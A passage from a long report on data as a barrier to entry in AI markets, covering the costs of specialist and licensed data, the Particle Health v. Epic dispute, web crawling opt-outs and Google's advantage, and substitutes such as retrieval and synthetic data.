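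Fixed training settings may also put varied text at a disadvantage. The Basque experiments in *BERnaT* (2025) needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments to the model at each step, to keep training stable as the text became more diverse. An analyst who used the same settings for every dataset might blame the text for poor results that the settings caused.

### Later training on expert and task data

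The best data mix can differ between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tested datasets of worked reasoning at both stages. Models benefited from broad and varied examples in pretraining, but a small set of high-quality examples with long solutions worked best in fine-tuning. Doubling the mixed-quality fine-tuning data made the models worse at mathematics.

An entrant therefore needs much less data for this stage, but the data have to be good, and good examples often come from experts, whose time is expensive. The entrant may also be able to avoid pretraining its own model by fine-tuning one that another developer has released. In the bilingual experiments, continuing to train an existing model on filtered text brought gains consistent with those from using filtered text from the start.

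### Removing one subject from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot provided a rare test of removing one subject's data from the training of a very large model. It wanted to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro without making cyberattacks much easier. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but kept general coding skills. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

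Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model without the material still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, probably better general coding and longer training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as built on the same base as K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning.

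The 33% is a poor estimate of what a model can do without data on hacking, because K3 was weaker in general and Moonshot had not removed hacking from its training in the same way. The comparison between 90.5% and 81% is better, but Moonshot changed both the text and the practice tasks, so we can't tell which mattered more. Some knowledge of hacking also surely remained, because ordinary programming material explains bugs and how to fix them. If the base model had already learned from the deleted text, removing it from later training would have had even less effect.

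The result suggests that strong general skills can replace much of the data an entrant would otherwise need on a closely related subject. It doesn't show that they can replace data on something public text barely covers, such as how one hospital's patients responded to a drug. The entrant would also need a general model as good as Kimi, which few firms can train.

### How test scores mislead

Developers often choose filters using the same tests they later use to report success. Penedo and colleagues tried 16 candidate filters and kept the three that most raised the average score on a set of benchmarks. Some of that gain may be luck, and a filter chosen this way can also favour text that resembles an exam. Their educational classifier favoured school-level knowledge, and scores rose most on tests of that knowledge. The model trained on the text it selected was worse at predicting text from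 Reddit and the broad web than the model trained on the original collection. The selected text also had less about business, entertainment and travel, so a firm building a shopping assistant might prefer the original collection. A better check is to set aside some tests, ideally based on real customers' requests, until the choice of data is final.

Test questions can also leak into the training data, since people post them online. Li and colleagues searched for pages with both a question and one of its possible answers, deleted the matches and retrained the model. Its MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leakage of this kind did not explain its success. Such a search can miss reworded or translated questions. Questions written after the training data was collected are safer.

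Small-scale experiments are still useful despite the problems with repetition and filtering. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several scales and found that results for models with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 400 million and 0.96 with results at 1.4 billion. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used small models to choose training text for a model with 760 million parameters. The chosen text beat a random selection at every size of small model tested, and the benefit began to shrink only when the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the larger model's. Neither study tested models as large as the largest commercial ones, so a close result between two datasets at small scale should not decide a competition case.

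### What an entrant with less text can match

For general language tasks, an entrant with enough compute can come close to the performance of a firm with several times as much text. It can filter public pages, train on the best ones up to about four times, and add code or other sources where its collection is weak. Li and colleagues' model came within two points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU with about a sixth of the tokens. The methods are public. Penedo and colleagues used a classifier to grade 15 trillion tokens in the equivalent of only 6,000 hours on a single high-end chip.

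That model was small, however, and an incumbent can filter its text just as well. An incumbent with more text and more compute can also keep pages that an entrant's filter would discard. The scaling formula suggests that its lead from volume alone would be small once both firms have trillions of tokens, but a firm limited to a language with 100 million tokens is far from that point.

The entrant has a more serious problem if the text it lacks contains facts that appear nowhere else. Neither filtering nor repeating other text can recover them. The same is true of an incumbent's records of what its users ask and which answers they reject, if no public collection resembles those records. The entrant then has to obtain the missing data or find another way to teach the model the same thing.

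## Estimating the cost of specialist data and of converting formats

Facts missing from public text are usually in somebody's records, and an entrant can often pay to get them. The relevant cost is that of making the entrant's product nearly as good as the incumbent's, which may be much less than the cost of copying the incumbent's archive. If the learning curve flattens at 200,000 records, the entrant pays the same whether the incumbent has one million records or five million.

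### Adding up the cost

Suppose a start-up wants to sell software that warns hospitals which patients are likely to develop kidney failure. It needs 200,000 patient records and can get 10,000 from each of 20 hospitals. The prices below are invented, but an analyst could replace each one with a real quote.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 20 hospitals × $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
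| Rights clearance | 20 contracts and ethics reviews × $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Mapping to a common format | 20 hospitals × $75,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Cleaning | 200,000 records × $2 | $400,000 |
| Expert labelling | 10,000 records × $32.25 | $322,500 |
| **Total before launch** | | **$4,022,500** |
| Renewal, each later year | 20 hospitals × $15,000, plus 2,500 new labels | $380,625 |

The labelling price is based on two doctors each spending six minutes on a record at $150 an hour, which comes to $30. They disagree on 15% of records, and a third doctor then decides, which adds an average of $2.25 per record. Over five years, the data would cost about $5.5 million.

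Doctors' time, the most obvious expense, makes up only 8% of the cost before launch. The three items that the start-up pays for separately for each hospital make up 82%. A quote for "labelling 10,000 records" would therefore greatly understate the cost of entry.

The estimate also depends on how many records are usable after cleaning. If a quarter of them lack a blood test that the software needs, 20 hospitals will supply only 150,000 usable records. The start-up then needs 27 hospitals, and the extra seven add $1,155,000 in collection, contracts and mapping alone.

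The start-up has to estimate time separately. If most hospitals sign within three months but one essential hospital takes a year, the start-up waits a year. It also has to estimate how much of the $4 million it could recover if the product failed. Hospital contracts often forbid resale, so most of the money would probably be sunk, though some of the mapping might be useful for a second product.

### Why fixed costs favour large firms

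A fixed cost stays the same however many customers a firm has, so a $3 million mapping job costs $0.30 per customer for a firm with 10 million customers and $30 per customer for a firm with 100,000.

Suppose each customer brings in $5 a year above running costs and the mapping lasts five years. A firm then needs 120,000 customers to recover the $3 million. The firm with 100,000 customers would lose $500,000 and should stay out, even if its software is just as good. The large firm recovers the cost from a little over 1% of its customers.

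The size of the cost matters less if the firm can do the work in stages. An entrant that starts with two hospitals has to map only those hospitals' records, and it can use the revenue to pay for mapping the third's. The analyst should therefore separate costs that the entrant must pay before its first sale from those that grow with sales. In the kidney example, the start-up needs records from all 20 hospitals to train an accurate model, so it can't postpone the mapping.

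Small firms can also share the cost through an intermediary. If one company does the $3 million job and sells the result to 30 firms with 100,000 customers each, the cost falls to $1 per customer, plus the intermediary's profit. This works only if the intermediary can get the records.

Language models have probably made converting data between formats cheaper, since they can suggest which fields match and extract facts from doctors' notes, so older quotes for this work may be too high. Someone still has to check the results, particularly where a wrong match could harm a patient.

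### What a shared format fixes

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely used standard for exchanging medical records. The standards body HL7 released the first draft for trial use in 2014, according to the US government post *Get Ready for a Showdown!* (2017). FHIR divides a record into standard parts, such as a patient, a test result or a prescription, and defines how one program requests them from another. A developer who has learned to read a FHIR test result from one hospital knows where to find the date, value and unit in a result from another.

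A shared format saves the most when there are many systems. Twelve systems with different formats need 132 one-way converters for each to read data from all the others. With a common format, each system needs only one converter into it and one out of it, or 24 in all.

Two valid FHIR records can still be hard to combine. One hospital may report creatinine, a blood test for kidney function, as 1.1 milligrams per decilitre under an international code. Another may report the same level as 97 micromoles per litre under a code created by its own laboratory. A program that ignored the units would treat the second patient's level as 88 times higher, and one that did not recognise the local code might miss the test.

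Free text poses a different problem because it has to be interpreted. FHIR can carry a doctor's note as an attachment, but a program still has to work out that "mother diabetic, patient not" means the patient doesn't have diabetes. Particle Health, a company that retrieves medical records for other businesses, sells this sort of further processing. API Evangelist, a site that profiles software interfaces, lists four delivery formats for Particle Health's data, including FHIR and flat files, along with services that remove duplicates and make records consistent.

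In the kidney example, suppose a shared format reduces the cost of mapping from $75,000 to $25,000 per hospital. The start-up saves $1 million, about a quarter of its pre-launch costs. It still has to pay for the contracts, the doctors and the conversion of local codes.

A standard format also does not give anyone permission to use the records, so a start-up can know exactly how to request a record and still not receive it. Epic Systems, which sells the most widely used electronic health record software in the United States, tells developers that anyone can read the specifications of its public FHIR interfaces without buying anything. But its published terms of use describe its open interfaces as a subset of its technology for exchanging data, and other interfaces may come with different terms.

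### Why portability needs compatible formats

Portability is a customer's ability to take their data to another supplier. If a medical practice changes software and receives its old records as scanned pages, it has its data, but the new software can't warn a doctor about an allergy recorded in them. Suppose converting the records costs $20,000 and the new software saves the practice $3,000 a year. The practice would need almost seven years to recover the cost, so it will probably not switch. If a common format reduces the cost to $2,000, switching pays off within the first year.

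The EU right to move personal data entitles people to a copy in a structured, machine-readable format. Under the law's preamble, companies need not maintain compatible systems, so much of the conversion cost remains.

Even perfect portability may come too late for an AI firm, because it transfers the records of customers who have already decided to switch. The kidney start-up needs 200,000 records before it has a product to sell.

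### Particle Health's suit against Epic

A dispute between Particle and Epic shows how much permission can matter when format is not the main obstacle. It concerns payer platforms, software that health insurers ("payers") use to retrieve medical records in bulk, store them and analyse them. Epic launched one in 2021, and Particle entered in 2023, serving "payviders", insurers that also provide treatment-related services. Particle obtained records through Carequality, a network with common rules for exchanging them.

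Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald (2025), in *Memorandum and Order*, set out Particle's account, which she had to accept as true at that stage. In March 2024 Epic filed a complaint with Carequality and stopped answering requests from 34 Particle customers, about a fifth of the total. Epic first blamed a technical problem but later confirmed that it had acted deliberately. It also began to require special approval for new Particle customers. Adding a customer had taken less than two days, but now it often took over a month, and in one case up to three months.

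Particle alleges that Epic offered to restore customers' access only if they left Particle. XCures, a healthcare analytics company, moved its connections to another intermediary, Kno2, and regained access soon afterwards. Particle also alleges that Epic's warnings to the industry deterred new customers, and that Particle's revenue growth fell to barely a third of its projections.

Epic's argument is partly about privacy. It told Carequality that Particle's customers were labelling requests as "treatment" when they wanted records for other purposes, and that Particle was hiding who was making them. In June 2024 Epic told its own customers that one Particle customer had used records to find people for class action lawsuits.

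Carequality banned two of the three customers at the centre of the complaint for a year. Particle had already dropped both after confirming that their requests were not for treatment. Carequality allowed the third to continue, subject to checks. It found that Particle had not masked its customers' identities and that its screening was "relatively robust", but put Particle under extra oversight for six months. Carequality did not think Epic was treating Particle differently from others, but told Epic to adopt clear, objective criteria for what counts as treatment and, for the next six months, to process new entries within two weeks.

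Epic's concern about misuse was therefore justified for two customers. It is less clear why Epic needed to cut off 34. If XCures was misusing records, moving it to Kno2 would not have stopped the misuse. Epic could answer that it distrusted Particle's screening rather than XCures itself, and Carequality's decision to order extra oversight somewhat supports that answer.

Privacy has remained an issue in later cases. According to Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability*, GuardDog Telehealth admitted to improper record sharing in another case involving Epic. But *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic dropped its claims against SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving over 100,000 records for financial gain. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records.

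#### What the court has decided

In its complaint, Particle Health (2024) described markets for health-record software, for supplying records and for payer platforms, and said it competes with Epic in payer platforms. Epic replied that Particle had singled out one group of customers from a much larger market, and denied that any of Epic's conduct was anticompetitive.

On 5 September 2025 Buchwald let Particle's three monopolisation claims proceed, along with its claim that Epic had interfered with Particle's contracts. She dismissed the claims of an unlawful agreement, defamation and trade libel, among others. MedCity News' *Judge Advances Particle Health’s Antitrust Lawsuit Against Epic* (2025) notes that no earlier antitrust allegations of this kind against Epic had progressed this far.

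In a cautious ruling, Buchwald accepted as plausible that insurers could not easily replace a payer platform with faxes and other manual methods, but she doubted whether Epic and Particle compete. Epic told her that its platform does not retrieve records in bulk for treatment, and Particle said that it does. Healthcare Dive quotes her as saying that Particle had yet to show that Epic had acquired its market power wilfully.

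The judge limited the first round of evidence to who buys the products, what the products do and what alternatives insurers have. Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward* quotes Brendan Keeler, a health-data specialist, who thinks the case could collapse if Particle cannot prove that payer platforms are a separate market. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit* reports that within two weeks the parties were arguing over what her order meant.

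In December 2025, Keeler (2025) called the exchange of evidence in *Particle Health Inc. v. Epic Systems Corporation* "deadlocked". The Sequoia Project, a health-data association, lists the case as pending in an undated entry.

Texas brought its own antitrust suit against Epic in December 2025. The state alleges that Epic's databases hold over 325 million patient records, covering more than 90% of US citizens, according to a summary by NAAG, the US association of state attorneys general. Keeler points out that Texas can demand documents before it sues and has already used that power. If those documents become public, Particle could use them too.

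The case is a reason to include the risk of losing access, as well as the price of getting it, when estimating an entrant's data costs. Suppose the kidney start-up depends on one network for all its renewals and estimates a 10% chance each year of being cut off. Its chance of keeping access for five years is only 59%. Adding a second source would cost more but might be worth it.

### Buying data from experts

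When a developer lacks examples of skilled work rather than records, it can pay people to write them. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best-known suppliers. Their contractors write difficult questions with worked answers, judge which of two model answers is better, and write marking schemes. They also build tasks for reinforcement learning. A task might include a copy of an accounting program, a job to do in it, and a script that checks whether the model did it correctly.

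Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours of work. Reuters reported that Surge's revenue in 2024 was over $1 billion, compared with $870 million for Scale.

Suppose an entrant wants 10,000 legal problems, each of which takes a lawyer three hours to write and check. At $85 an hour, the lawyers' pay comes to $2.55 million before the supplier's margin. A leading AI developer could easily afford this, but a firm that sells to a few hundred law offices might not.

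In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. This worried Scale's other customers, because a developer's orders for data can reveal what it is trying to improve. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but now intended to leave. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, though it had started before the deal. The following month Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its staff.

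Google could leave because other firms could recruit similar experts, so Meta's stake gave it little power to cut off rivals' supply of expert labour. An entrant can hire from the same pool, which makes this gap easier to close than the gap in hospital records. But it can't buy the datasets that incumbents have commissioned unless the contracts let the supplier resell them.

### Whether specialist data protect against general models

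Before paying for specialist data, an entrant should check whether a general model can already do the job. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced an early specialist model, BloombergGPT, with 50 billion parameters. Its training collection had 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

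Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 did better on most of the shared tasks, and much better at answering questions that required calculations from company reports. Bloomberg's archive wasn't enough to keep its model ahead of a stronger general one, but GPT-4 was probably trained with far more compute, so the comparison doesn't show that the archive was useless.

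A more recent example is MedGemma, a version of Google's open Gemma 3 model with extra medical training, released in 2025. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7%, against 74.9% for ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, scored up to three points more but cost about ten times as much to run. Specialist data made a small model nearly as good as a large one on this test, which matters to a firm that pays for its own computing.

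*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2025) compared two commercial assistants for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models on 1,000 test items. All three general models beat both assistants. The items tested medical knowledge and the quality of advice, and general models can learn both largely from published text.

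Private hospital records gave a different result. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of records from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, plus general web text. They tested it on five tasks, such as predicting which patients would return within 30 days and which claims insurers would deny. They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%.

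Without further training, existing models scored between 37% and 72% on four of the five tasks. After Lang1 and several general models were fine-tuned on the hospital's own labelled cases, a version of Lang1 with one billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times its size by about 4% to 7%. Since the general models were fine-tuned on the same cases, most of this lead probably came from Lang1's earlier training on hospital records.

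These tests used models from 2025, and newer general models would probably narrow the gap. But published text does not record which claims one insurer rejected last month, so general models cannot learn this from it. Specialist data seem to protect their owner from competition when the answer depends on events that only the owner recorded. An archive of expert knowledge that also appears in textbooks gives much weaker protection.

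#### Pooling private drug data

*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2023) reports on a project that tested whether drug companies benefit from each other's private data. Ten companies trained shared models on over 2.6 billion measurements of how more than 21 million small molecules behaved in laboratory tests. They used federated learning, in which each company trains on its own computers and shares model updates instead of data.

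All ten companies got better predictions together than alone. The gains were largest for safety tests and for how the body absorbs and clears a drug. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, but by less and less. Even a large drug company's archive therefore lacked useful information that its rivals had, and the companies could get some of the benefit of that information without handing over their records. In 2025 a group that included AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began similar work on private data about protein structures.

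### Suppliers that could learn from their customers

A company with valuable private data may lose its advantage by using someone else's AI model. For example, a bank that asks a model to review its loans has to send it the loan details and, often, the bank's own rules for judging them.

William Dinneen and Ben Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that leading AI developers will be tempted to learn from such inputs. The developers currently say they do not train on business customers' data, but Dinneen and Vagle think the incentive to change or evade that promise will grow with the developers' market power. Better models would make customers more dependent, which would give the developers more information, until they knew enough to compete with their customers.

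This is a forecast about incentives, not evidence that any developer has broken its promise. Large customers left Scale because of what a part-owner might learn, which suggests that the risk of losing customers is one check on such behaviour. That check is weaker when leaving is expensive, and Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a customer may face substantial costs in moving if it has fitted its data, security and staff training to one supplier's products. Customers would also find it hard to detect a breach, because a model that gets better at reviewing loans could have learned from many sources.

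A supplier that promises not to train on its customers' inputs can still learn from how they use its model. If it sees that thousands of law firms use the model to compare contracts, it knows which product to build next.

How much an individual customer could lose depends on the data it sends. The bank reveals little if it sends one loan at a time without saying which borrowers later defaulted, because a rival would need those outcomes to train a lending model. It reveals much more if it uploads twenty years of loans with their outcomes. A company that doesn't want to rely on its supplier's promise can run an open model on its own computers, but it has to pay for the hardware and staff, and may have to accept a weaker model.

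## Checking what an entrant can use instead

An entrant that can't afford to reproduce an incumbent's data may be able to use another source instead. The substitution test is whether that source would make the entrant's product good enough to win customers. For each source, the analyst needs to check five things, any of which can rule it out: the price, whether the owner will supply this particular firm, how much quality the product would lose, whether the firm may legally use the data for this purpose, and how long the data would take to get.

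Suppose the cassava entrant has no photographs of its own and finds a free collection of 40,000. Half have licences that forbid commercial use. The other 20,000 come from another continent, where the plants look a little different, and a trial shows that each is worth about 0.4 of a local photograph. The entrant therefore has the equivalent of 8,000 local photographs. Its app would misdiagnose 14.1% of plants on the learning curve used earlier, compared with 10.3% for an incumbent with 64,000 photographs.

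The incumbent can download the same collection, but this would lower its error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Free data can therefore narrow the gap even when everyone has them. Whether the entrant can then compete depends on whether farmers would accept its remaining mistakes, perhaps for a lower price.

### The case that substitutes already exist

Abbott and Marar, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argue that developers of generative AI already have enough substitutes. They count an entry cost as a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry and leaves consumers worse off than a regulator's attempt to fix it would. On this definition, a gap in data could stop being a barrier just because the available remedy got worse. The definition may be a sensible test for whether to intervene, but an analyst can't use it to determine whether entrants can get the data.

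Entrants can use large public datasets. Common Crawl covers 50 billion web pages, and LAION, a free collection for training image models, has 5.85 billion images with captions. New developers have also raised enough money to license data. By March 2024, Anthropic had raised $5 billion, Aleph Alpha $641 million and Mistral $553 million. By November 2024, 17 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of Google's and Meta's models a year earlier.

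The companies with the most user data did not take the lead in chatbots. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 61.3% of the market in December 2025 and Google's Gemini had 14.6%, although Google had far more data on what people search for and click on. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't need that data to enter. It is weaker evidence about a firm entering now, because OpenAI has since collected many of its own users' conversations.

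Some of their other evidence is weak. Abbott and Marar write that developers trained GPT-3 and xAI's Grok entirely on public web data, but the source they cite for Grok also mentions X, the social network that Elon Musk owned along with xAI. They point out that anyone can scrape the public posts Meta trains on, but a company doesn't have permission to copy millions of posts just because it can see them. They also expect help from decentralised networks such as Bittensor, which pays contributors in digital tokens and had 64 active projects in February 2025, but the number of projects isn't evidence that the data are good.

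Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, uses data heterogeneity as an argument against data barriers. The value of data depends on context, quality, legality, format and freshness, so data that help with consumer search may be of little use for chip design or accounting. An incumbent in one application therefore can't count on dominating another. An AI legal assistant needs statutes, cases and a law firm's own documents, while a factory's software may need only that factory's sensor readings and manuals.

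This is right, and it helps correct the idea that a company with a lot of data has an advantage everywhere. But if data for one application are a poor guide to another, then easy entry into chatbots doesn't show that entry is easy in hospital prediction or web search.

### Why data are hard to buy

Abbott and Marar's argument depends on working data markets. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) gives two reasons why these markets often don't work. The first is a severe form of the Arrow paradox that Martens described, because a buyer who inspects a dataset can keep a perfect copy.

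If sellers won't allow inspection, good data may leave the market. Suppose half of the medical image collections on sale are worth $1 million to a buyer and half $200,000, but buyers can't tell which is which. They will offer at most the average, $600,000. If the owners of good collections won't sell for less than $700,000, they withdraw. Buyers then realise only poor collections remain and offer $200,000.

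A seller can reduce the problem by training the buyer's model on its own computers and reporting how much the model improves. The buyer learns what the data are worth without seeing them, but it has to hand over its model and trust the seller. This arrangement is easier for two large companies with lawyers than for a start-up buying from a stranger.

The second difficulty is legal status. An entrant can't tell from a file whether the seller cleared the copyright or whether the people in it consented, and even an investigation may not establish this. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action by authors and publishers. The judge had ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies.

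For comparison, HarperCollins reportedly licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 each, so taking the books first and paying later was not obviously more expensive per title, although the settlement also required Anthropic to delete the files. But only a rich company can survive a settlement of that size, so the same legal uncertainty is more dangerous for a small entrant, which may have to buy expensive licences or do without the books.

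Markets for other goods have overcome similar problems. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who work at Open Data Labs, give the example of grain, whose buyers argued constantly about quality until official grades and standard contracts made one seller's wheat comparable with another's. Data may be harder to grade because a dataset's value also depends on what the buyer already has. A collection of tax rulings might be worth a lot to one firm and nothing to a competitor that already owns a copy.

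### What licences cost

Companies do trade data despite these problems. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, including these:

| Seller | Buyer | Data | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News archive and new articles | Over $250 million over five years |
| Tempus | Not stated | Anonymised patient and genetic data | $200 million over three years |
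| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| Wiley | Several AI companies | Scientific publications | $23 million |
| Freepik | Unnamed AI companies | About 200 million images | About $6 million |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title |

Wiley's figure comes from the company's proxy filing, but many of the others come from press reports. Buyers and sellers keep most contracts private, so the list probably over-represents large and newsworthy deals.

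Price determines which gaps an entrant can fill with licences. Many start-ups can afford Freepik's images at 2 to 4 cents each, but books cost far more. If a book has about 100,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would take ten million books and cost $50 billion at HarperCollins's price. Li and colleagues used 2.6 trillion tokens to train a fairly small model. No entrant is likely to replace free web text with licensed books at that price, so licences make more sense for a few thousand titles on a subject the web covers badly.

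Most of the licences let the owner sell the same data to someone else. An entrant should first check whether a licence is exclusive, because if it is, the entrant can't buy that data as a substitute at any price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify the News Corp deal as exclusive and think exclusivity raised its price. News Corp also received part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services. An entrant without a product can't offer credits, and a publisher that builds its systems around OpenAI's models will find it harder to switch to another provider.

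Sellers are also fairly large. Individual writers and photographers usually have too little material to be worth negotiating with, so publishers and platforms sell many people's work in bulk. Only seven of the 24 deals pay the people who created the work. Dealing with a few large sellers saves an entrant time, but each has more power to refuse or to ask for a high price.

### Crawling the web

Crawling, which means using a program to copy web pages, is far cheaper than licensing. A website can list which crawlers may visit in a file called robots.txt. The file does not itself block crawlers, but the website's owner can also block them technically or sue.

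Many website owners began using robots.txt files to restrict crawlers soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) documented the change by auditing the websites behind C4, a lightly filtered collection of web text. In about a year, robots.txt files had closed off more than 5% of all tokens in C4, but more than 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. A count of pages still open to crawlers would therefore understate the loss, because the best sources closed at a higher rate. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

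These restrictions hurt late entrants more than firms that had already copied the pages. Writing about news loses its value much faster than writing about history, so an entrant could train on an old archive of history pages but would need current permission or another source for news.

#### Why publishers treat Google differently

Publishers can block each company's crawler separately. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, keeps its place in Google's search results, but it disappears from them if it blocks Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search. Jing (2026), in *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field*, argues that this gives Google an advantage over every other AI developer.

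In 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, a control that lets publishers keep their pages in search but out of training for its Gemini models. Jing writes that a large majority of major news publishers now block OpenAI's crawlers, but that far fewer block Google's AI-specific one. An earlier count by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler.

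Even publishers that use Google-Extended have only partly opted out. In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 it held a hearing on remedies. Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* reports that Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told the court that the control covered only DeepMind's work. Google's search division could still use opted-out pages to train its own models, including those behind AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results.

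The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), a filing by one side in the case, describes how a publisher could keep a page out of AI Overviews only by giving up all the short extracts Google shows with its results or by leaving Google Search altogether. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified that blocking Google would be "economically prohibitive" for most publishers. The filing also describes a Google presentation from April 2024 in which the company considered giving publishers more choice. Google kept the existing system and decided to "silently update" its documentation.

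#### Where the 80 billion tokens came from

Jing puts the advantage at about half of Google's training corpus, or 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. The figure comes from a 2024 Google draft, *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3*, which discussed how to build a version of Gemini for search. One proposal was to add back the pages that Google had filtered out because publishers had opted out through Google-Extended. When the judge asked Collins whether opt-outs had removed 50% of the tokens, Collins said that was correct.

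But the draft gives the figure "just for" one subset of the corpus. The subset appears in the scanned exhibit as "Indies", which may be a misreading of "Indics", meaning Indian languages. The number of tokens is also too small to fit Jing's interpretation, because Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, almost a hundred times as many. The exhibit therefore shows that opt-outs removed half of one subset, but not what share they removed from all the data Google had.

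The figure could still matter if the subset is Indian-language text, which is much scarcer than English. According to the corrected scaling formula, doubling 80 billion tokens lowers loss by about 0.05, compared with 0.007 for doubling 14 trillion. The comparison is rough because the formula describes a different collection of text and Google would also train on other languages.

Google also pays for some of the text it uses, including $60 million a year to Reddit. The draft was a proposal, so it doesn't prove that the search team added the pages back. But Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified that the team uses opted-out content to fine-tune its models. On balance, the evidence shows that Google can use some text that its rivals would have to license or do without, but nobody outside the company has shown how much this improves its models.

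#### How the court, the UK and Google responded

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google give publishers more choice. He found that this remedy had no relationship to the illegal conduct in the case, which concerned contracts that made Google the default search engine. He did not find that publishers already have a real choice. PPC Land's *Google emphasizes AI competition after court rejects Chrome breakup demands* quotes the court's description of publishers as "caught between a rock and a hard place". The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade group, complained in *Court Remedies Ruling in Google Antitrust Case* that the ruling left publishers without a remedy.

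The UK's Competition and Markets Authority intervened in June 2026, announcing what it called a fairer deal for publishers. Another article in The Sling, the competition-policy site that published Jing's argument, objected that the measures still let Google take value from publishers through AI Overviews without paying them.

Google argued at the hearing that its dominance in search did not stop other AI companies from competing. Collins gave the example of a chatbot that doesn't need an index of the web because it gets sports scores from a company under contract with its developer. As for publishers, Google claimed in an internal document that pages linked from an AI Overview get more clicks than they would as ordinary results. The plaintiffs cited other Google documents to argue that such features reduce clicks on web results overall. Both claims can be true if the few linked pages gain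 clicks while the rest lose them.

### Looking facts up instead of training on them

The sports-score example suggests another substitute, which is to have the model look up a fact when a user asks instead of learning it in training. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding when the purpose is to tie the answer to a source. It works well for prices, opening hours and a company's own documents. It doesn't help much with skills, because reading a page about diagnosing cassava disease doesn't replace training on thousands of photographs.

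For general questions, the developer needs an index of the web, and few firms have a good one. Turley testified that ChatGPT struggles with accuracy if it can't reach current information. According to the plaintiffs' filing, ChatGPT relied on three outside suppliers of search results, and OpenAI was also building its own index.

Google sold grounding to outside developers, but only for use with Google's own models, and it gave its Gemini app richer results than it gave them. Google made a special arrangement for Meta, and OpenAI wanted similar access. Around October 2024, Anthropic also asked for a deal. According to the filing, Google recognised while considering Anthropic's request that helping a competitor this way threatened its own products.

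An entrant should therefore ask what would happen if its supplier withdrew access to a search index, just as it would with hospital records. A developer that needs only sports scores can choose among several suppliers, but one that has to answer any question about the web may end up depending on a competitor. The court has since ordered Google to share some search data and to supply search results to certain rivals.

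### Synthetic data

A firm can generate as much synthetic data as its computing budget allows, but what the data add depends on what the firm already knows. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, divide synthetic data into transformed, augmented and simulated data, and argue that each kind is only as reliable as its underlying assumptions about the real world.

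Transformed data are real records altered to hide private details. A hospital might shift each patient's age by a random amount while keeping the overall pattern of ages the same. An entrant still needs an owner willing to share the data, but altering the records first can make the owner more willing. The altered records are usually less accurate, and the alteration may fail to protect privacy, as Netflix found after it released supposedly anonymous film ratings in 2006.

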